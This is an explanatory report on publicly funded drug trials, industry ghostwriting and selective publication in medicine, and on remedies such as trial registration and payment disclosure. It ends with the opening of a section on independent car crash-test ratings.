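The National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, part of the NIH, paid for the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), the heart-rhythm trial that ended in 1989 with more deaths among treated patients. Doctors were already giving two of the drugs it tested, encainide and flecainide, to people who had survived a heart attack.

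CAST began enrolling patients in June 1987. According to Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the researchers first gave patients the drugs openly and kept only those who then had fewer irregular heartbeats. So by the measure that the drug companies' favored scientists had used, the treatment worked in everyone who entered the main trial. The researchers then randomly assigned these patients to a drug or a placebo.

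NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died over an average of ten months, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo. That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated. *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1991) attributes 43 of the deaths on the drugs, and 16 of those on the placebo, to irregular heartbeats, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The researchers stopped giving the two drugs in April 1989. They kept testing a third, moricizine, until August 1991, when they found that it was also causing excess deaths.

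The Women's Health Initiative, another NIH project, tested a much more common treatment, hormone therapy after menopause. By the late 1990s millions of American women were taking hormones, many of them hoping to prevent heart disease as well as hot flashes. Hormone users had less heart disease than other women, but they also tended to be richer and healthier to begin with.

The main manufacturer, Wyeth, had paid for its own trial in 2,763 women who already had heart disease, and in 1998 the researchers reported no benefit. A company will sometimes take such a risk if a good result would open a large new market. The NIH trial, which cost about $260 million, enrolled 16,608 mostly healthy women aged 50 to 79 and gave half of them Wyeth's pill, a combination of estrogen and a progestin.

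The researchers stopped this trial in July 2002, after an average of 5.2 years. They estimated in *JAMA* that if 10,000 women took the pill for a year, there would be 8 more breast cancers, 8 more strokes, 8 more blood clots in the lungs and 7 more heart attacks or coronary deaths. There would also be 6 fewer colorectal cancers and 5 fewer hip fractures. The extra risk to any one woman was small, and a trial of ordinary size would have missed it.

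Many doctors think the reaction to these results went too far, because the women in the trial were 63 on average, while most women who want hormones for hot flashes are about ten years younger and start with a lower risk of heart disease. In November 2025 the FDA announced that it would remove the warnings about heart disease, breast cancer and dementia from the boxed warnings on these products. The doctors' criticism is reasonable when it concerns how people applied the trial to younger women, but the NIH had tested hormones as a way to prevent disease in older women, and they failed for that purpose.

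### Old drugs against new ones

Diuretics, which lower blood pressure by making the body shed salt and water, date from the 1950s. Between 1982 and 1992 they fell from 56% to 27% of US prescriptions for blood pressure drugs, though nobody had shown that the newer drugs prevented more heart attacks. To find out whether they did, the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute ran the Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT) from 1994 to 2002, with 42,418 participants. The trial cost $130 million, according to KFF Health News' *Use of Low-Cost Diuretics To Treat High Blood Pressure Did Not Increase*.

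*Major Outcomes in High-Risk Hypertensive Patients* (Furberg, Wright and colleagues, 2002) reported the main comparison of three blood pressure drugs in 33,357 people. The estimated share who would have a heart attack or die of coronary disease within six years was 11.5% on the diuretic chlorthalidone, 11.3% on amlodipine, which Pfizer sold as Norvasc, and 11.4% on lisinopril. Heart failure was more common with amlodipine than with the diuretic (10.2% against 7.7%), and stroke was more common with lisinopril than with the diuretic (6.3% against 5.6%). Health Beat's *We Have Comparative Effectiveness Research* gives typical yearly prices of $25 for a diuretic, $250 for a drug of lisinopril's type and $500 for one of amlodipine's.

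Furberg and colleagues concluded that diuretics were superior and that doctors should try them first. Michael Weber, the editor of a hypertension journal, objected in American Medical News (2004) that the drugs "seemed to be similar". Weber was right about the main outcome. The case for superiority rests on secondary outcomes such as heart failure. The comparison with lisinopril is also a little unfair, because the trial's rules discouraged doctors from adding the drugs they would normally combine with it, and those patients ended up with slightly higher blood pressure. The extra strokes on lisinopril appeared only among black patients. But the diuretic costs a tenth as much, so similar results on the main outcome are a good enough reason to start with it.

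Three companies donated drugs to ALLHAT, and according to The American Prospect, Pfizer also gave $40 million to have its drug Cardura included. The researchers stopped the Cardura part of the trial early, and patients on the drug were about twice as likely to develop heart failure as those on the diuretic. Pfizer then sent its sales staff scripted answers for worried doctors. It could not suppress the result, because the NIH institute controlled the data and decided whether to publish.

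The National Institute of Mental Health, part of the NIH, spent about $43 million comparing schizophrenia drugs in the Clinical Antipsychotic Trials of Intervention Effectiveness (CATIE). *Effectiveness of antipsychotic drugs in patients with chronic schizophrenia* (Lieberman, Stroup and colleagues, 2005) compared perphenazine, an old generic, with several of the newer drugs that had outperformed one another in company trials. The study recruited 1,493 patients at 57 sites. Its main measure was how long patients stayed on their drug, which reflects both whether the drug works and whether patients can tolerate the side effects.

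Most patients stopped taking the drug they were given. MDedge's *Which antipsychotic do I choose next?* lists the shares who had stopped within 18 months: 64% on olanzapine, 74% on risperidone, 75% on perphenazine, 79% on ziprasidone and 82% on quetiapine. Perphenazine, the old drug, ranked third of the five. Olanzapine had the lowest share but also caused the most weight gain and related problems.

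Critics of CATIE complained about its doses, as Heres and colleagues had about those in the companies' trials. MDedge's *CATIE's surprises* notes that the average dose of ziprasidone was 30% below what experts consider equivalent to the olanzapine dose. The perphenazine dose was also low by older standards. Public funding evidently doesn't guarantee the right dose, but the institute had no drug to sell, so there is less reason to suspect that its mistakes all favored one side.

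### Two eye drugs from one company

The Comparison of Age-Related Macular Degeneration Treatments Trials (CATT) had the clearest financial stakes. In the "wet" form of macular degeneration, leaky blood vessels grow under the retina and can destroy central vision. Genentech developed Lucentis to treat it. While doctors waited for the FDA to approve Lucentis, they began injecting tiny amounts of Avastin, a closely related Genentech cancer drug. Lucentis cost about $2,000 a dose and Avastin about $50.

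Genentech had nothing to gain from proving that Avastin, the $50 drug, worked as well. Kikut (2017), writing for the University of Pennsylvania's eye institute, says the company also had no incentive to ask the FDA to approve Avastin for use in the eye. The NIH's National Eye Institute paid for a $26 million trial comparing the drugs instead.

Martin, Maguire and colleagues (2011), in *Ranibizumab and Bevacizumab for Neovascular Age-Related Macular Degeneration*, enrolled 1,208 patients at 44 centers. They gave each drug either monthly or only when the disease was active, and counted how many more letters patients could read on an eye chart after a year. They had decided in advance that a difference of less than five letters (one line on the chart) would not matter.

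| Schedule | Letters gained: Avastin | Letters gained: Lucentis | First-year cost: Avastin | First-year cost: Lucentis | Price gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly | 8.0 | 8.5 | $595 | $23,400 | $22,805 |
| As needed | 5.9 | 6.8 | $385 | $13,800 | $13,415 |

More than 250,000 Americans a year were getting treatment for the disease. If all of them would otherwise have had Lucentis, using Avastin would have saved about $3.4 billion a year on the as-needed schedule (250,000 × $13,415) and $5.7 billion on the monthly one. The real saving was smaller because Avastin was already the more widely used drug. If 100,000 patients were on Lucentis, switching them would have saved between $1.3 billion and $2.3 billion a year, depending on the schedule.

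The trial itself was cheap by comparison. Medicare and private insurers paid for most of the Lucentis, which added roughly $11 million in the first year to the $26 million. At the smaller price gap, treating fewer than 3,000 patients with Avastin instead of Lucentis for one year would save enough to cover the total cost.

The one worrying result was that 24.1% of Avastin patients had a serious health problem during the year, usually one that put them in the hospital, compared with 19.0% of Lucentis patients. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 25. Martin and colleagues noted that the extra problems were of many different kinds and that patients who got more injections did not have more of them. They concluded that the gap could be due to chance, to differences in the patients' health at the start or to a real difference in risk, and that settling the matter would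 take many more patients. Genentech could have paid for a larger safety study, but the study might have shown that its cheaper drug was as safe as its more expensive one.

### Who pays for these trials

The NIH paid for all five trials. Its budget was about $48 billion in fiscal 2025, mostly for laboratory science and other work unrelated to comparing drugs. The White House proposed cutting the budget to $27.5 billion for 2026, but Congress kept it slightly above the 2025 level. In April 2025 the health department said it would end the contracts of the Women's Health Initiative's regional centers, which were still following the participants, but reversed the decision within days.

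Congress created a more specialized funder, the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), in 2010. Health insurers, and employers that run their own health plans, pay a yearly fee for each person they cover. The fee was $3.47 for plan years ending in the twelve months to September 2025, and $3.84 for those ending in the following twelve. Congress adds a fixed sum each year, $338 million for fiscal 2025 and $355.5 million for 2026. PCORI has well under $1 billion a year, but studies comparing treatments don't have to compete with cancer biology for that money. Unlike the levies on tobacco firms, the fee is charged to those who pay for the treatments, and they could save money if a cheaper one works as well.

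In one PCORI trial, researchers gave 15,076 heart patients either a low or a standard dose of aspirin. In 2021 they reported no significant difference in deaths, heart attacks or strokes. No company would have paid for the trial. PCORI has some ties to industry, since the law reserves three board seats for makers of drugs, devices and diagnostic tests. The law also forbids PCORI to use a cost per year of healthy life to decide which treatments are worth recommending.

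Industry still pays for most drug trials. The National Pharmaceutical Council's *Do Early Signals Persist?* (2026) counted 17,194 industry-funded and 2,288 government-funded trials of approved drugs that started between July 2014 and June 2025, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. It did not count how many compared one treatment with another.

The Council, an industry body, published the figures in June 2026 to argue that a 2022 law letting Medicare negotiate some drug prices had discouraged research. After the law passed, industry trials starting each month fell by 37%, from 144 to 92. But government trials also fell, by 28%, from 18.7 to 13.4. The Council found no significant change in government trials once it allowed for an earlier decline. The law's price cuts give a public funder no reason to run fewer trials, so something else was probably reducing both kinds. The drop in government trials is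 worse for anyone who wants more independent comparisons, because there were so few to begin with.

### Slow, dated and ignored?

Critics say that public trials take so long that medical practice changes before they finish. The best example is a smaller trial within ALLHAT, which compared a cholesterol-lowering statin with usual care. NHLBI's *Antihypertensive and Lipid-Lowering Treatment to Prevent Heart Attack Trial (ALLHAT)* explains that, over the trial's eight years, usual care came to include statins, some of them stronger than the one being tested. The researchers ended up comparing two groups that differed only slightly in statin use, and found no significant difference in their outcomes.

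Not all public trials are slow, though. CAST produced its main result in under two years, and CATT published its results a little over three years after enrolling its first patient. ALLHAT took longer because heart attacks are rare enough that researchers must follow many people for years. A company would need about as long to get the same answer.

John Flack, a doctor at Wayne State University who had consulted for drug companies, told reporters in 2008 that ALLHAT's question of which single drug was best had become "outdated". Many patients need two or more drugs, and generic versions of the newer drugs had narrowed the price gap. But Furberg and colleagues had already recommended including a diuretic in any combination where possible. And the price gap had existed for years, so a trial that started ten years earlier would have saved far more money.

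The most damaging criticism is that doctors often kept prescribing as before. *Antihypertensive Medication Classes Used among Medicare Beneficiaries Initiating Treatment in 2007–2010* (Kent, Shimbo and colleagues, 2014) cites earlier studies in which the share of new patients starting on the recommended type of diuretic rose only 5–10% after ALLHAT and the guidelines based on it. In the paper's own data, the share fell from 19.2% in 2007 to 17.9% in 2010. Curt Furberg, who had chaired ALLHAT's steering committee, blamed drug companies for attacking the findings. That is probably part of the explanation, but doctors also had less reason to switch after later research found little difference between the drug types.

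Doctors reacted very differently to the Women's Health Initiative. Prescriptions for Wyeth's combined hormone pill fell by about two-thirds within a year. Encainide left the US market after CAST. Doctors seem to respond quickly when a trial shows that a drug kills people or gives them cancer, but slowly when it shows that a cheaper drug is just as good. One reason may be that switching a patient to a $25 pill saves money mainly for an insurer.

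If so, better incentives should help more than better trials. *The Effects of Mandatory Prescribing of Thiazides for Newly Treated, Uncomplicated Hypertension* examines a Norwegian rule that required doctors to start most such patients on a diuretic. At the 61 practices studied, diuretics' share of first prescriptions rose from about 10% to 25% and stayed there. ALLHAT on its own produced a much smaller change in the United States. Even under the Norwegian rule, though, most first prescriptions were for other drugs.

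*A quasi-experimental test of an intervention* offers weaker evidence from an American veterans' clinic. Diuretic use there shifted upward around the time the staff heard that their medical center might keep any savings, which they hoped to spend on another clinician. Use had already been rising, so the timing may be a coincidence.

Health systems that could bargain made more use of CATT. Kikut reports that some countries stopped covering Lucentis and that England negotiated a lower price for it. Medicare could not bargain then and kept paying about $2,000 a dose. The 2022 law lets it negotiate the prices of some drugs and requires it to consider how each one compares with the alternatives.

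## Publishing the results: ghostwriting, paid experts and missing trials

The FDA sees a company's full file on a new drug, but most doctors rely on journal articles and talks by respected specialists. When a trial ends, the company that paid for it usually has a large say in whether to publish, who drafts the paper, whose names go on it and who presents it to doctors. Outsiders know how some companies have used that power mainly through lawsuits against them.

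### Papers on hormones, drafted to order

More than 14,000 plaintiffs sued Wyeth over breast cancers that developed while they were taking Prempro, the combined hormone pill tested in the Women's Health Initiative. The journal *PLoS Medicine* and *The New York Times* intervened in the case and got about 1,500 documents unsealed. In *The Haunting of Medical Journals*, Fugh-Berman (2010) used them to trace the work of DesignWrite, a medical communications company that Wyeth hired. Fugh-Berman had first read the documents as a paid expert witness in the litigation, but received no payment for the article.

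DesignWrite's main business for Wyeth was ghostwriting, in which a firm or its contractor drafts a scientific paper and publishes it under other people's names without disclosing this. Wyeth's marketing department held monthly meetings to plan the papers. DesignWrite wrote a first draft, revised it in response to Wyeth's comments, and sent the approved version to the academic who would be named as its author. If the academic had comments, DesignWrite wrote a third draft to address them. It then helped submit the paper to a journal and replied to the journal's reviewers.

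DesignWrite charged $25,000 for each of four papers on trials of low-dose Prempro. A review article cost $20,000 at first and $25,000 later. From 1997 to 2003 the company produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications on Wyeth's hormone products. Fugh-Berman found no evidence that anyone paid the academics for signing. But universities promote people partly on their publications, and *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* points out that this gives those who sign ghostwritten papers an advantage over colleagues who write their own.

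Review articles were especially useful to Wyeth. US law forbids a company to promote a drug for uses the FDA hasn't approved, but a journal article doesn't count as promotion. DesignWrite's reviews suggested that hormones might prevent Alzheimer's disease, Parkinson's disease, vision loss and wrinkles. The 1998 trial, which Wyeth had paid for, found no benefit to the heart, but ghostwritten articles kept defending the idea that hormones helped it.

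In April 2001 Wyeth and DesignWrite held a meeting on breast cancer in Philadelphia. They chose the speakers and topics, and wrote down beforehand the messages the talks should convey, including that the evidence linking hormones to breast cancer was weak. DesignWrite turned the speakers' slides into a journal supplement, which went to 128,000 physicians. The supplement acknowledged an "unrestricted educational grant" from Wyeth but did not mention DesignWrite. The meeting, the supplement and its accreditation as continuing education for doctors cost Wyeth $413,140.60.

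Some of the academics resisted. One found many factual errors in an outline and would not agree to be an author until DesignWrite made numerous changes. Another tried to credit the ghostwriter as a coauthor but failed. Fugh-Berman concludes that authors could generally revise a paper as long as they left the marketing messages intact.

### Merck's papers on Vioxx

The Vioxx lawsuits produced a similar set of documents, which Joseph Ross and colleagues analyzed in *JAMA* in 2008. Merck employees often prepared the papers on clinical trials, alone or with a publishing company, and then recruited academics, many of whom appeared as first or second author. One draft listed its lead author as "External author?". Merck's marketing staff planned the review articles, hired a company to write them and offered academics a fee to be listed as author, often as the only one.

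Ross and colleagues also checked whether 96 published articles disclosed financial ties to Merck. Of the 24 trial papers, 22 disclosed that Merck had paid for the work. Only 36 of the 72 reviews disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author.

A writer in The Rheumatologist searched the same document database for some of the authors whom Ross and colleagues had implicated, and found nothing to connect Merck with the writing of their articles. Steven Ferris, a New York University psychiatry professor who worked on one of the trials, denied that the paper on it was ghostwritten. Ross and colleagues relied on the documents and did not interview the authors, so they may well have treated some people unfairly. An academic who helped run a trial and then edited the company's draft has a much better claim to be an author than one who signed a finished review. But the counts of missing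 disclosures don't depend on who wrote the articles.

### Specialists who speak for the company

A key opinion leader is a respected specialist whom a firm pays to advise, speak or write about its products. DesignWrite advertised that it had run more than 10,000 speaking programs for clients over twelve years, and it described the reviews it planned for Wyeth as "opinion leader–endorsed".

*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2005 that Merck had studied how much Vioxx doctors prescribed after attending discussion meetings about the drug. Doctors who attended a meeting led by another doctor prescribed $623.55 more Vioxx over the next year than doctors who did not attend. For meetings led by a sales representative, the difference was $165.87. Merck calculated that hiring a doctor to speak was the better investment, even after the fee. Doctors who attend a meeting about a drug may already be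 thinking of prescribing it, so the meetings probably didn't cause all of the extra prescribing.

### Study 329

In 2001 the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* published a trial known as Study 329. The paper concluded that paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil, was safe and effective in adolescents. SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), had paid for the trial. For eight weeks, 275 depressed teenagers were given paroxetine, the older drug imipramine or a placebo.

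Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015), in *Restoring Study 329*, reanalyzed the trial according to its original protocol. One of the protocol's two main outcomes was the fall in each patient's score on a standard depression scale. Under the protocol, a difference of 4 points would be large enough to matter to patients. Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on the placebo. The gap between paroxetine and placebo was 1.6 points, and the differences among the three groups were not statistically significant (p = 0.20). Neither drug did better than the placebo on any outcome in the protocol.

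The 2001 paper reported significant benefits on four other outcomes, none of which was in the protocol. According to the company, its staff had added them in an analysis plan about two months before learning which patients had received which treatment. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for that plan and never got it. The company's internal report on the trial compared each of the two drugs with the placebo on 28 measures, using two versions of the data, for a total of 112 comparisons. If both drugs were useless, chance alone would make five or six of these look significant, and about half of those would favor a drug.

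The paper also obscured the harms. The company's coding system classed suicidal thoughts and self-harm as "emotional lability", so a reader skimming the table of side effects could easily miss them. The paper reported that 11 patients on paroxetine and 2 on the placebo had serious adverse events, but it attributed only one of the 11, a headache, to the drug.

To check the harms, Le Noury and colleagues needed the original patient forms, about 77,000 pages. GSK let them read the forms only through a remote desktop, which was so slow that in practice one person did the work. They got through the forms of 93 patients, mainly those who had dropped out, and at least 1,000 pages were missing. They still found side effects that were absent from the company's patient listings: 23 on paroxetine, 17 on imipramine and 10 on the placebo. They concluded that paroxetine had increased suicidal thoughts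 and behavior. They ran no statistical tests on the harms, and each group had only about 90 patients, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

Le Noury and colleagues call the 2001 paper "largely ghostwritten", which its authors deny. GSK told Le Noury's team that the paper reflected the authors' honest views and was not misleading. By then the company had already faced legal action over the paper. New York's attorney general sued in 2004, and in 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal charges involving Paxil and other drugs. These included charges that it had promoted Paxil for adolescents and helped to publish a misleading article.

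The paper is still in print. Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025) reports that other papers had cited it 451 times and that the journal first attached a warning to it in September 2025. Three weeks earlier, a lawyer who had represented the families of children who died by suicide after taking Paxil sued the journal's owner and publisher. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that a judge dismissed the suit in March 2026, ruling that a journal article is not a consumer good. The journal had not finished its review by then.

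### Antidepressant trials that never reached the journals

Erick Turner, a psychiatrist who had once reviewed drugs for the FDA, used the agency's reviews to count the results that companies had not published. These reviews cover nearly all of a new drug's trials, because the FDA sees the failed ones as well as the successful ones. For *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner and colleagues took the reviews of 12 antidepressants, which covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial.

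The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and the companies had published 37 of them. Of the other 36, which were negative or questionable, 22 were never published. Another 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and only 3 were published with results that agreed with the FDA's judgment. A doctor who read every published paper would have found 51 trials, 48 of them apparently successful.

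Leaving trials out of the journals also made the drugs look more effective. Researchers often express a drug's effect as the gap between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients' scores vary. Calculated this way, the effect was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's full set. If the standard deviation were about 8 points, as it was partway through Study 329, those effects would be gaps of 3.3 and 2.5 points on the depression scale. The drugs still beat placebo on average, but by less than doctors had reason to think from the journals.

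Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing papers or journals had rejected them. Journals do prefer positive results, but that preference can't easily explain the 11 papers that presented a failed trial as a success.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the work for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
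|---|---|---|
| Trials known to the FDA | 74 | 30 |
| Positive according to the FDA | 38 (51%) | 15 (50%) |
| Published | 51 | 24 |
| Apparently positive in print | 48 (94%) | 17 (71%) |
| Effect size, all trials | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size, published trials | 0.41 | 0.29 |

Companies had openly reported 7 of the 15 newer trials that failed, or 47%, compared with about a tenth of the older ones. Six were unpublished, and five of those tested vilazodone. The other two, both of desvenlafaxine, looked positive in print. The paper on them pooled their data and handled dropouts differently from the FDA's main analysis, which made the combined result significant. For the two newest drugs, Turner and colleagues found no missing or distorted trials. Four drugs is a small sample, but the improvement looks real.

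### Better results from equally careful trials

Antidepressants could be an unusually bad case. In a 2017 Cochrane review, Andreas Lundh and colleagues compared industry-funded and other studies of drugs and devices across medicine. According to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, the review covered 75 earlier papers that had compared more than 8,000 trials.

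This review is the source of the 27% difference in favorable results between industry-funded and other studies (risk ratio 1.27, 95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If 60 of 100 independently funded studies favored a treatment, about 76 of 100 industry-funded ones would. Industry-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). For harms, the ratio was 1.37, but the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to tell which group reported harms more favorably.

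Poor methods don't explain the gap. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how well the two groups of studies randomized patients, concealed the assignments or followed patients up. Industry-funded studies were more likely to have adequate blinding, meaning that patients and doctors didn't know who was getting which treatment (ratio 1.25). But their conclusions matched their own results less often (ratio 0.83). A reader who checks only the methods section will therefore miss most of the problem, which lies in the choice of comparison, what the company publishes and how the authors describe it.

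More recent evidence is mixed. Siena and colleagues studied heavily cited trials from 2019 to 2022. The results favored the company's product in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding. Successful trials attract more citations, which probably raises both figures. *Comparative efficacy and acceptability of 21 antidepressant drugs*, published in 2018, pooled 522 trials after a thorough search for unpublished data, and found that industry funding made no substantial difference to how many patients improved or dropped out. This could mean much of the bias disappears once the missing results are included. But few of the 522 trials were free of industry money, so the comparison was weak.

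### Registering trials and posting results

A company can hide a failed trial more easily if nobody knows it took place. In 2004 a group of leading medical journals announced they would publish only trials whose organizers had registered them publicly before enrolling patients. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005. The 2007 law that followed Vioxx required registration for most drug trials beyond the earliest stage.

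A register also lists the outcomes that the researchers planned to measure, so a reader could have spotted the four extra outcomes in Study 329. This only helps if someone checks the paper against the register, and journals often don't. Starting in 2015, Ben Goldacre and colleagues compared 67 trials in five leading journals with their registered plans or protocols. They found enough discrepancies in 58 of the trials to write letters of correction, and the journals published 23 of the letters.

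The 2007 law also requires sponsors to post summary results on a government website, usually within a year of finishing the trial, whether or not a journal publishes them. Nicholas DeVito and colleagues reported in 2020 that sponsors had met the deadline for 41% of 4,209 trials and had posted results late for another 23%. The government can fine sponsors for each day of delay, but Turner and colleagues noted in 2022 that it had left more than $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

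Posting trial results can work when someone enforces it. GSK had to put the results of all its trials online, so *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression* (Sugarman, Loree and colleagues, 2014) could analyze every placebo-controlled paroxetine trial the company had sponsored for those conditions, published or not.

### Disclosing payments

Since 2013, drug and device makers have had to report nearly all their payments to US doctors and teaching hospitals, a requirement later extended to some other clinicians. A public database called Open Payments lists the payments and names the recipients. CMS, the federal agency that runs it, puts the total for 2025 at $14.67 billion. PALTmed, an association of clinicians in long-term care, breaks this down into $9.50 billion for research, $3.92 billion for speaking, consulting, meals and other general payments, and $1.25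 billion in ownership stakes. General payments were $3.33 billion the year before, according to CMS (2025), so they rose by 18%, and disclosure evidently hasn't led doctors to refuse the money.

It would have done little about Wyeth's ghostwriting either. The database would not have included Wyeth's payments to DesignWrite, which was neither a doctor nor a hospital, and the academics apparently received nothing for signing the articles.

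Disclosing who funded a trial can even mislead readers. In a 2012 experiment, Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues gave American internists summaries of invented drug trials. The doctors were much less willing to prescribe a drug when the summary said a company had funded the trial than when it said the NIH had, even if the trial was rigorous. Some skepticism makes sense, but a large, careful company trial deserves more trust than the doctors gave it. Knowing who funded a trial helps readers much less than knowing which trials and outcomes are missing.

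### Releasing the data and the FDA's letters

Releasing patient-level data is the most thorough remedy, because outsiders can redo the whole analysis. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* uses the example of Study 329, where researchers needed the original forms to reclassify side effects that the company had mislabeled. But the reanalysis came out 14 years after the paper and covered a third of the patients' forms. Few teams will do that much work on one trial, and companies still rarely share such data. Data sharing may do more good by deterring companies from misreporting results than through the reanalyses themselves.

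When the FDA turns down a drug application, it sends the company a "complete response letter" listing what was wrong. For decades most of these letters were secret, so companies could describe them as they liked. A 2015 FDA analysis, cited by the HMP Global Learning Network, found that companies' public statements left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and effectiveness. They also left out 40% of its requests for a new trial.

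In October 2002 the FDA wrote to GSK agreeing that Study 329 and two other trials had failed to show that Paxil worked in depressed children and teenagers. Doctors reading the journal article on Study 329, published a year earlier, had no way of knowing that GSK and the FDA both accepted this.

In July 2025 the FDA published about 200 old rejection letters for drugs it had since approved. That September it released 89 more and promised to publish new ones promptly. Some companies adjusted to the policy. BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* (2026) reports that Disc, a biotech firm, released its own letter when it announced its drug's rejection in February 2026.

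The FDA stopped publishing new letters in April 2026, after an unnamed company filed a petition complaining that the agency had failed to black out some confidential information. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) reported the pause on July 10. The agency resumed that day with 14 letters, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), and had 458 in its database by mid-August. It planned to propose a formal rule in October. A rule would help, because a single petition was enough to halt the current practice for three months.

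None of these measures deals directly with ghostwriting. Journals now ask authors to state what each of them did and to name any professional writers, but editors mostly have to trust these statements. In 2011 the law professors Simon Stern and Trudo Lemmens proposed treating academics who sign ghostwritten papers as participants in fraud. The *PLoS Medicine* editors discussed remedies in *Ghostwriting Revisited* (2011) but saw "few solutions in sight".

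### Bias without a company

In DeVito's study, the odds that a company had posted its trial results on time were about three times those for universities and other sponsors outside industry and the US government. Large companies have staff whose job is to meet such deadlines, while a professor may have moved on to the next grant. Professional writers can also be useful if the paper names them. A 2016 study found that trial papers with acknowledged writing help reported more of the recommended details, though some of the study's authors worked for a company that sells such help.

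Critics of industry have interests too. Two members of the team that reanalyzed Study 329 had done paid work for people suing GSK over paroxetine. Le Noury and colleagues admit that some of them came together because they doubted the original paper. To address this, they followed the company's own protocol, coded side effects without knowing which drug each patient had taken, and released their data, which is more than most company papers offer readers.

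Publicly funded researchers can also leave bad results unreported. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large heart trials funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found that 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their plans. Existing treatments may have become harder to improve on, but Kaplan and Irvin suspect that earlier researchers had more freedom to choose which outcome to emphasize.

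The closest parallel to Turner's work is a study of talking therapies for depression, which have no manufacturer. In 2015 Ellen Driessen, Turner and others traced 55 NIH-funded trials and found that researchers had never published 13 of them (24%). Adding the missing results reduced the apparent effect size of therapy from 0.52 to 0.39, so the journals had overstated the benefit by about a third, much as they had for the drugs. Readers can learn about a company's bias from a funding statement, but not about a therapist's faith in a therapy, so the government should enforce its deadlines for posting results as strictly for universities as for companies.

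## Rating cars for safety: crash tests by insurers, governments and consumer groups

A drug company usually pays for the trials of its own product and often helps to write them up. Car makers also crash-test many of their own cars, but insurers, governments and motoring clubs run separate tests and publish the ratings that buyers see. A maker can sell a car with a poor rating or none at all.

### The legal minimum

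The main American car safety law dates from September 9, 1966, according to the notes in the U.S. Code (2023). Under it, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets standards for brakes, seat belts, crash protection and much else. NHTSA explains that each standard is a minimum and that carmakers must certify that their vehicles meet every standard that applies.

This system is called self-certification. In 1971 a manufacturer of tow-truck bodies in Chattanooga wrote to ask about lamps and mentioned that it had no record of the department's approval. NHTSA replied that it does not "approve" vehicles.

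NHTSA checks self-certification by buying some models and testing them against the standards. A maker that finds its cars fall short must promptly tell the agency and fix them for free, and it faces further penalties if it can't show it took reasonable care. Self-certification suits cars better than it would suit drugs, because a crash test is quick and anyone with a crash-test laboratory can repeat it.

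But buyers can't use a legal minimum to compare two cars that both meet it, and a maker that meets it has no legal reason to do better. Some minimums are also too low. Many headlights that met the federal standard lit the road poorly, according to IIHS (2025), the research institute that American car insurers fund.

### Who runs the tests and who pays

Three insurance associations founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) in 1959 to support other people's work on road safety. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, William Haddon, a doctor and the first federal highway safety chief, became its president in 1969 and oversaw its change into a research organization. IIHS opened a crash laboratory in rural Virginia in 1992 and published its first crash test ratings in 1995.

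Insurers and their associations provide all of IIHS's funding. More than 100 companies belong, and IIHS's *Membership* puts their share of American private car liability premiums at 94%. Each company pays a share of the budget in proportion to its premiums. An insurer that tested cars on its own would bear the whole cost, while its competitors' claims would fall just as much. Sharing the cost solves this problem, which the makers of generic blood pressure pills never solved.

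Insurers gain from finding faults because they pay for injured people and wrecked cars. They can also see which faults cost the most. IIHS's sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, collects claims from insurers that receive about 85% of the premiums. Some of the tests follow directly from those claims. IIHS began rating head restraints in 1995 because neck sprains and strains are the injuries that American drivers report most often to their insurers. It later rated systems that stop a car from backing into things, even though such crashes seldom hurt anyone badly.

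Insurers don't bear the full cost of the harm cars do. A car policy pays nothing when exhaust fumes make a stranger ill, so insurers had little reason to look for emissions-test cheating like Volkswagen's. Policies also cap what they pay for an injury, and liability cover pays nothing for the death of a driver who caused the crash. In the long run, competition should turn lower claims into lower premiums, so insurers keep only part of the savings from safer cars. IIHS nevertheless puts a lot of effort into protecting drivers who hit trees, so its staff evidently don't follow the members' narrow financial interest very closely.

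Taxpayers fund the second tester, the US government's New Car Assessment Program (NCAP). NHTSA set it up in 1978 under a 1972 law and has used five-star ratings since the 1994 model year. The agency both sets the legal minimum for safety and rates cars on how far they exceed it.

Euro NCAP, based in Leuven, Belgium, published its first results in 1997. Its members include several European governments, motoring clubs, consumer groups and an insurers' research center. The members pay for some of the tests, and car makers pay for many of the others. The tests can still count as independent research because Euro NCAP controls the procedure and the published score.

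### One crash, from the dealer to the score

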